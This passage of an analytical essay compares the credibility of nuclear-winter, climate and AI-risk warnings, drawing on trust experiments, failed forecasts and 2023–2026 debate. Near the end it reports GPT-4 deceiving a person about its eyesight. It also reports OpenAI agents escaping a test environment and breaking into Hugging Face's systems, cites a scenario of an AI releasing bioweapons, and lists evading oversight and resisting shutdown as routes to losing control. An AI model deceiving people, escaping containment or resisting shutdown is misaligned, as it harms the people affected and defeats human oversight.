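| Finds the figure more uncertain | d = 0.43 (62%) | d = 0.88 (73%) |
| Trusts the figure less | d = 0.15 (54%) | d = 0.55 (65%) |
| Trusts the source less | d = 0.03 (51%) | d = 0.21 (56%) |

Giving a range barely reduced trust in the source. The vague sentence reduced trust more, but mainly in the number, which is reasonable because people should rely on a figure a little less when they learn it is uncertain. People's views on migration affected how much they trusted the migration figure, but not how they reacted to the caveat.

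Words such as "estimated" and "around" left trust intact because readers didn't register them as caveats. In the second experiment, people who saw a range twice as wide did not find the figure noticeably more uncertain. Readers notice that a scientist has expressed doubt but seem to have little idea how much, unless someone tells them what a normal range looks like.

In the BBC trial, on 15 October 2019, 1,531 readers answered questions about an article reporting that unemployment had risen from 3.8 to 3.9 per cent. One version added that the true figure lay between 3.7 and 4.1. That range includes 3.8, so readers of that version had good reason to wonder whether unemployment had risen at all. They found the figure only slightly more uncertain than other readers did (d = 0.19), and they trusted the figure, the statisticians and the journalist just as much. The trial shows that a real news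 story can give an honest range without losing readers' trust. But the readers had chosen to answer a survey about a BBC article, and they already rated the statisticians' trustworthiness at 5.3 out of 7.

Nearly all of these figures describe the present or the past. Warnings concern the future, and the results for forecasts conflict. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, a 2023 paper, cites a study in which people who saw a forecast of COVID-19 deaths given as a range expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number.

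Lauren Howe, Jon Krosnick and colleagues found the opposite for sea level in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (2019). A representative sample of about 1,200 Americans read a prediction of sea level rise. One group saw only the most likely amount, another also saw the worst case, and a third saw both the best and worst cases. Adding both cases raised trust in scientists and acceptance of the message by only a few percentage points, while adding only the worst case raised neither.

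Some participants also read that nobody could predict the full effects, because storm surges are unpredictable. Howe writes in *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?* that this admission undermined the benefit of stating the range, and Stanford News (2019) reported that the gains "may be nullified".

This is a narrower form of Schneider's bind. Scientists who can quantify their uncertainty lose little credibility by stating it and may gain some. Those who must admit that part of the danger can't be quantified gain none, and the most serious warnings are usually of this kind. If Howe's result holds generally, the range in the IPCC's 2007 sea-level projection made the panel more believable, and the caveat about the ice sheets cancelled that gain. An author who cared only about being believed would then have left out the caveat, which was the more important of the two.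 But the result comes from one experiment about one prediction, and the COVID-19 finding is a reason not to rely on it too much.

None of these experiments tests Schneider's worry that a hedged statement would never get on television, because every participant was given a text and asked to read it. An experiment that tested this would have to include editors as well as readers.

### Does advocacy cost credibility?

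Kotcher, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, showed 1,235 Americans a Facebook post by an invented climate scientist. The post had six versions, ranging from a plain report of a finding to a call for a particular policy. Readers found him about equally credible in five of them, including one in which he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power stations, but less credible when he called for more nuclear power stations. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not differ between the versions.

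The nuclear result suggests that readers object to particular policies more than to advocacy itself. But with only about 200 people per version, the experiment would probably have missed a loss of credibility smaller than about d = 0.3. It also used one post by a stranger, whereas Carl Sagan and James Hansen campaigned for years under their own names while opponents attacked them.

Surveys cover more people than experiments but can't isolate a cause. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, questioned 71,922 people. Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and 52 per cent thought scientists should be more involved in making policy. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that decades of environmental warnings have ruined the reputation of science. The warnings could still have done some damage,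 since nobody knows how much people would have trusted scientists without them.

The survey was also about scientists in general. People tend to see climate scientists differently, according to *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists*, the published plan for a large American experiment. The plan cites a 2023 finding that people credit scientists who present both sides of an argument with more expertise, and a later finding that messages written for American conservatives did not change their trust in scientists.

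### Forecasts that expired

Critics of alarm often worry about a slower process, in which the public stops listening after repeated predictions fail to come true by their stated dates. In *Apocalypse now?* (2021), Rode and Fischbeck collected 79 forecasts of climate catastrophe made since the first Earth Day in 1970. The dates of 48 had passed by the end of 2020, and all 48 forecasts were wrong, according to *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a Carnegie Mellon University release. About 43 per cent of the 79 forecasts included no mention of uncertainty about the date. The release names Paul Ehrlich, who called some of his predictions of environmental collapse a "near certainty", and Prince Charles, who set a new date when an old one passed.

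All 48 forecasts on the list failed, and David Rode himself explains part of that record. A forecast of the end of the world can only ever be seen to fail, because nobody would be left to record a success. This doesn't explain every failure on the list, because an ecosystem could have collapsed by a stated date and left people alive to record it.

Dates in warnings are also easy to misread. A Washington Times opinion article (2023) discussed a 2018 tweet in which the activist Greta Thunberg passed on a warning that climate change would wipe out humanity "unless we stop using fossil fuels over the next five years". The writer conceded that the five years were a deadline for giving up fossil fuels, not a date for extinction, but still declared that her zero hour had expired. When such a deadline passes without disaster, the warning is neither refuted nor confirmed, but an activist who then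 sets a new deadline invites the suspicion that the first meant nothing.

Rode and Fischbeck also observe that the predicted catastrophe is always about 20 years away. Forecasts made before 2000 put it 22 years ahead on average, and later ones 21. Individual forecasts varied widely. Only 11 of the 79 date from before 2000, so at least 37 of the 68 later ones had expired by 2020 and must have put the catastrophe less than 21 years ahead. The others put it further ahead, which raised the average to 21.

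Rode and Fischbeck's most useful finding concerns attention, the half of Schneider's argument that the experiments on caveats leave out. Forecasts that mentioned no uncertainty turned up in more search results. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81 per cent of their forecasts and non-scientists in less than half, so the least qualified forecasters were often the most visible. Rode and Fischbeck suspect that the media are biased against uncertainty rather than against science. Fame may explain some of the pattern, because famous non-scientists get more search results than professors whether or not they mention uncertainty. Still, this is real-world evidence that forecasts with caveats get less attention.

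Rode and Fischbeck did not ask any audience whether the failed forecasts had changed its mind. They say that a string of failures "can undermine the public's trust", which is plausible, but a count of forecasts can't establish it. They recommend that scientists make frequent small predictions, with stated uncertainties, so that people can learn how far to trust the large ones. Small predictions can also damage scientists' credibility, as Sagan's forecast for the Kuwait oil fires did.

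### Crying wolf about the weather

Weather warnings offer a better test, because they come often and people soon learn whether they were right. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Similar tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of past warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate went with 12 to 29 per cent more expected deaths. This was probably because people there had stopped taking shelter, though Simmons and Sutter did not measure how people responded to warnings.

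*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports four surveys of 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States. A county's actual false-alarm rate for tornado warnings did not predict whether people said they would protect themselves, and residents thought the warnings more accurate than they were. Survey answers are weaker evidence than records of tornado deaths, but these results make it harder to believe that every false alarm reduces trust by a fixed amount.

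Neither study transfers easily to climate change or nuclear winter. A family in Alabama may hear several tornado warnings a year from the same agency. Climate warnings come from thousands of people over decades, and listeners rarely keep track of who said what. None of the climate experiments followed an audience for nearly that long, and none tested whether people would believe a scientist whose earlier warning had proved wrong. These data can't show whether Sagan or Ehrlich reduced later scientists' credibility.

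LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, tested repeated false alarms in a laboratory game. Volunteers decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Slightly fewer false alarms made no significant difference to whether they followed the advice. Telling them the probability of frost made them more likely to follow it and improved their decisions. This is the best experimental support for Schneider's advice to state the odds, but the volunteers learned after every decision whether the roads would have frozen, and people cannot get such feedback on a warning about 2100.

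## How the AI-risk debate uses these precedents, 2023–2026

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bill McKibben, who wrote one of the first popular books on global warming, also signed. He said it would be smart to think this one through, given "our failure to heed the early warnings about climate change". The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* (2026) treats his signature as a reason to distrust the statement, and calls AI doom "the climate template, reproduced almost line for line".

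McKibben describes climate change as a warning that people ignored, while The Dossier describes it as a series of alarms whose predicted dates passed without the predicted events. The climate record contains both kinds of warning, so the precedent alone can't show which kind the AI warning is.

### Lists of failed predictions

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Within days *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026), an Issues & Insights editorial, grouped his warning with Greta Thunberg's tweet about fossil fuels and Paul Ehrlich's 1970 forecast that 100 to 200 million people a year would starve. It also mentioned nuclear winter.

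Ehrlich predicted a specific number within a specific decade, and he was wrong. The editorial ignores that Thunberg's five years were a deadline for giving up fossil fuels. It also opens by quoting Coxon as saying "AI can kill us all by the end of the decade." He had written that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" in that time, and the editorial gives his full sentence a few lines later. The shortened version drops the attribution and changes "could" to "can". Stephen Schneider's critics had shortened his words in the same way.

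Ben Landau-Taylor makes a much better case in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026). He traces a pattern back to the fear, after the First World War, that ever more powerful weapons would destroy civilization. Intellectuals identify something that would destroy civilization if taken to an extreme, and their reasoning is usually sound. Some then vividly describe it happening within a decade or two, using looser assumptions that they still label as assumptions. Activists and journalists drop the labels. After twenty or thirty years the public loses interest, though no one has refuted the original argument.

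Landau-Taylor thinks the mistake is to jump from "possible in principle" to "happening soon". In the nuclear-winter dispute, Brian Martin had found a similar confusion between what could happen and what was most likely. It is fair to check AI predictions for this error, but Landau-Taylor says each one still deserves to be examined on its technical merits.

His historical examples are weaker than the test he proposes. Nuclear winter is a forecast about the aftermath of a war that has not happened, so it does not belong on a list of disasters that failed to arrive. He cites the Kuwait oil fires and the Canadian wildfire smoke of 2017 against the theory, but leaves out the Australian smoke that sunlight lifted to 30 kilometres in 2020. He also counts pollution among the false alarms, although he writes that wealthy countries mandated the clean-up in the 1970s. If governments act on a warning,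 the absence of the disaster is not good evidence that the warning was wrong.

The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, complains that AI forecasters have protected themselves from being proved wrong. Hans Morgenthau declared in 1979 that nothing could prevent a nuclear world war, and he lost credibility as the years passed without one. But someone who gives AI a 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade can say ten years later that they were "90 percent right". Survival will indeed hardly count against such a forecast, but the same is true of any honest estimate of a small risk, such as an engineer's one-in-twenty chance that a reservoir will be full.

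Defenders of the AI warnings answer that almost no dated prediction of an AI catastrophe has reached its deadline. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of the field, said in 2023 that AI might outsmart people in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call him wrong before 2043. Defenders also argue that proposing to regulate models above a certain size is not the same as predicting that they would kill anyone. Both points are sound, but warnings without dates cannot build a record of success either. Landau-Taylor notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most influential of those who expect extinction, makes a point of giving no dates.

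The evidence for AI warnings has sometimes been exaggerated. Many news reports described how OpenAI's GPT-4 pretended to have poor eyesight so that a person would solve a visual puzzle for it. Zhang (2026), in the Chinese newspaper article *AI末日论*, which draws on reporting in *Nature*, writes that it later emerged that the researchers' prompts had led the model to do this.

Some critics of climate alarm take the AI warnings seriously. The British writer Andrew Doyle recalls the ecologist Guy McPherson's prediction that there would be no humans left by 2026, and expects readers to dismiss AI fears as more of the same. He thinks that would be a mistake, because many of the people warning about AI have formidable credentials.

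### Lessons for people who give warnings

Others use the two cases to guide how they warn about AI. In February 2024 the security researchers Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack argued in *Today's AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that AI is more like nuclear winter than nuclear war. They wrote that comparing AI with the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. They preferred to describe AI as a disruption that spreads through global systems in uncertain ways, and gave disinformation and political polarization as examples.

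This comparison fits recent nuclear winter research, in which a few degrees of cooling ruin harvests and trade collapses. It fits the 1983 version poorly, because Carl Sagan used nuclear winter to argue that a war could end the human species. Nobody has a calculation for polarization like the one that estimates how much sunlight a tonne of soot blocks.

In the summer of 2026, a climate campaigner published *Notes from the other existential risk*, which offers five lessons, the most useful of them about thresholds. The campaigner writes that many people came to see the 1.5 °C target as a cliff edge, although the science described many thresholds at different temperatures. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5 °C, the climate movement had to explain that it had not lost. Arguments over when "artificial general intelligence" will arrive could leave AI campaigners in the same position.

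The campaigner also regrets treating adaptation as surrender, writing off China, and expecting a big enough crisis to force action. The campaigner regrets relying on facts and fear too, and says this produced denial and helplessness. The experiments on climate messages support that claim only weakly, since frightening messages had little effect on beliefs in either direction.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, advise AI campaigners to stop leading with extinction. They tested messages on 1,063 people, and existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children did best. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They think *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, moved the public because millions of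 people still remembered bombed cities.

A warning of extinction has since drawn wide attention, which complicates this advice. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for a similar resignation post by OpenAI's Jan Leike in 2024. But Lichtenberg thinks the public was receptive because Americans had turned against data centres and feared for their electricity bills, which fits the view that everyday worries lead people to the larger one. He also warns that a belief can spread because people keep hearing it, whether it is true or false, so 100 million views don't make Coxon more credible than Leike.

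The advice raises Schneider's problem of balancing honesty with effectiveness. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that extinction is a real risk but want campaigners to talk about jobs because that mobilizes people. Even if each message were true, this emphasis could understate the danger campaigners fear most and leave the public with a poor idea of it.

### Comparing the cases feature by feature

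*To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* (Second Thoughts, 2023) lists many similarities between the two problems, such as a wide range of harms from one cause, but also several differences that matter for judging a warning. The table extends the comparison to nuclear winter.

| Feature | Nuclear winter | Climate change | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Soot cools the ground; the amount of soot is uncertain | Greenhouse gases warm the Earth, by an amount modellers can estimate | No agreed theory leads from a system's abilities to a catastrophe |
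| Measurements | Wildfires and oil fires as partial tests | Temperature, sea level and ice, every year | Test scores and incidents, but no measure of the danger itself |
| When people can check the claim | After a nuclear war | Within a few decades | Every year for abilities; perhaps never for extinction |
| Who warns | Mostly university scientists | Climate scientists, against industry opposition | Outside researchers and the companies that build AI |
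| Who assesses the evidence | Expert committees, now a UN panel | The IPCC | The International AI Safety Report |

AI risk differs from these precedents most in lacking a theory. The New York Times' *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World* points out that physicists concluded within months of the discovery of nuclear fission that it could be used to make a bomb. A decade of debate about AI has produced no such agreement. James Hansen could start from the fact that carbon dioxide traps heat, and his opponents argued about how much. The closest equivalent for AI is a verbal argument that a system more capable than people, with goals that conflict with theirs, would get its way. People can accept every step of that argument and still disagree enormously about how great the risk is.

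The probabilities that AI researchers quote are therefore personal judgements. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, and Hinton has put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory. Outsiders hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety give those odds of a crash before take-off. Researchers would prevent some of this confusion if they followed Schneider's rule and said whether a probability comes from measured frequencies or from judgement. But even a 1 per cent chance of extinction would justify expensive precautions by the villagers' formula.

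Surveys give very different impressions of what specialists think. Zhang reports that a University College London survey of about 4,000 AI researchers found only 3 per cent worried about existential risk. Answers to such a question depend heavily on its wording, which Zhang doesn't give. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 2 per cent might reasonably say they are worried or that they are not.

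### When the company gives the warning

For decades, few people in the fossil-fuel industry would admit there was a climate problem, and America's weapons laboratories have mostly doubted nuclear winter. By contrast, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed the 2023 statement. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* remarks that nobody forced them to rank their own product with thermonuclear war.

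AI companies' warnings about their own technology would normally be good evidence, because they are admissions against interest. But these warnings may also serve the companies. Nature's 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the spectre of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and drives countries to compete. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long doubted the industry's promises, similarly argues that independent campaigners gave AI companies free publicity and helped persuade the US government that it needed their technology. If he is right, the warnings sped up the AI development they were meant to slow. Nothing similar happened with nuclear winter, because no company was selling a product that the warnings could promote.

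Some executives' warnings show signs of self-interest. According to New Humanist's *He who fights monsters and AI*, Elon Musk accused Google DeepMind in 2016 of wanting one mind to rule the world, and now says people can trust his own company to build superintelligence. But advertising doesn't explain well why people resign, or why more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development.

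Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* also objects that journalists assume the people who make a technology know best what it will do. Building a language model does not make someone an expert on how governments, armies or markets will respond to it. Hansen faced a similar objection when a lawyer made him concede that he was not a glaciologist. But there were glaciologists to ask, whereas no established field studies how a society loses control to machines.

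### The assessment body

The International AI Safety Report, which experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio publish, is AI's closest equivalent to an IPCC assessment. Its February 2026 edition found that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports. It left open whether progress through 2030 would stall, continue at its current pace or accelerate sharply.

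The IPCC also gives a wide range for the warming from doubled carbon dioxide, 2 to 5 °C, but it calls that range "very likely", meaning it has at least a nine-in-ten chance of containing the true value. The AI report gives no probability for its range. The range is more like a set of emissions scenarios without probabilities, so readers can pick one case and call it the forecast, as many did with RCP8.5.

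Reticence about probabilities is easier to defend here than it was for emissions. Climate scientists had a tested theory that they could combine with rough odds on future coal use. The AI panel would have to guess both how AI will progress and what the consequences will be, and a number would make the guess look more reliable than it is. The panel could still set out which experts expect what, and why, as Oppenheimer and his co-authors recommended to climate panels.

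### How AI forecasts have done

The best-known AI forecast is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors. In one of its endings, an AI called Consensus-1 releases biological weapons to make room for solar panels and robot factories. After many readers took the title as a prediction, Kokotajlo and his co-authors added a note at the top to explain that 2027 had been their most likely year, while their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2032.

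The two statements are consistent, because a most likely year can be earlier than a median if the remaining probability stretches far into the future. But the title gave only the earliest figure, and the explanation was at first in a footnote. Readers had similarly treated RCP8.5 as a likely outcome, although its creators had never called it likely.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors later graded their own scenario, which runs from April 2025 to the end of 2027. They judged that real progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace they had described, and afterwards at nearer 75 per cent. The scenario would end in mid-2029 at the slower pace and in late 2028 at the faster one. Both dates fall within the range of their medians. This is a respectable result for a vivid scenario, though forecasters who grade their own work make many small choices about what counts as a correct prediction.

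Other forecasters erred in the opposite direction. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The most publicized forecast had predicted faster progress than occurred, so there are examples for anyone who wants to argue that AI forecasters exaggerate or that they are too timid. Casey Mock, a technology-policy researcher at Duke University whom Marcus quotes, says that the predictions of the "doomer community" have been "nearly without exception, wrong". That is hard to reconcile with the record on capabilities, although Mock mainly complains that its members misjudged politics.

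In *The Doom Franchise*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) argues that even the accurate AI forecasts deserve little credit. He calls scenarios such as *AI 2027* "design documents, not forecasts", because they collect what engineers and executives say they intend to build, and companies then spend trillions of dollars building it. He compares the AI forecasts with *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 computer study of resource depletion, and with the doom forecasts of climate activists, whom he finds more sympathetic.

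Zeke Hausfather's method of judging old climate models by how much warming they predicted for a given forcing offers a way round this objection. AI forecasts could likewise be judged by how much improvement they predicted for a given increase in computing power. Suppose a forecaster expected companies to use a hundred times more computing power and gain 40 points on a test. If they use ten times more and gain 20, the forecaster predicted twice too much progress but was right about the gain from each tenfold increase. Recht's argument would then apply only to the forecast of how much computing power companies would use.

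A perfect record of forecasting test scores would not test the forecast of catastrophe, just as Sagan could not use a good climate model to work out how much smoke a burning city would produce. According to Axios, AI would have to get much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down before people could lose control. Benchmarks may measure the planning, but whether AI systems would do the rest and whether people would fail to stop them are separate questions.

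Incidents are more informative about those questions. In July 2026, five months after the safety report appeared, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Notes from the other existential risk*, by a campaigner, recalls that some people quickly played this down as a test with the guardrails switched off. The disabled guardrails are a reason not to assume that ordinary products would do the same, but the agents still got into a system outside the test. Similarly, in January 1992 NASA found one of the conditions for an Arctic ozone hole without knowing whether the others would follow.
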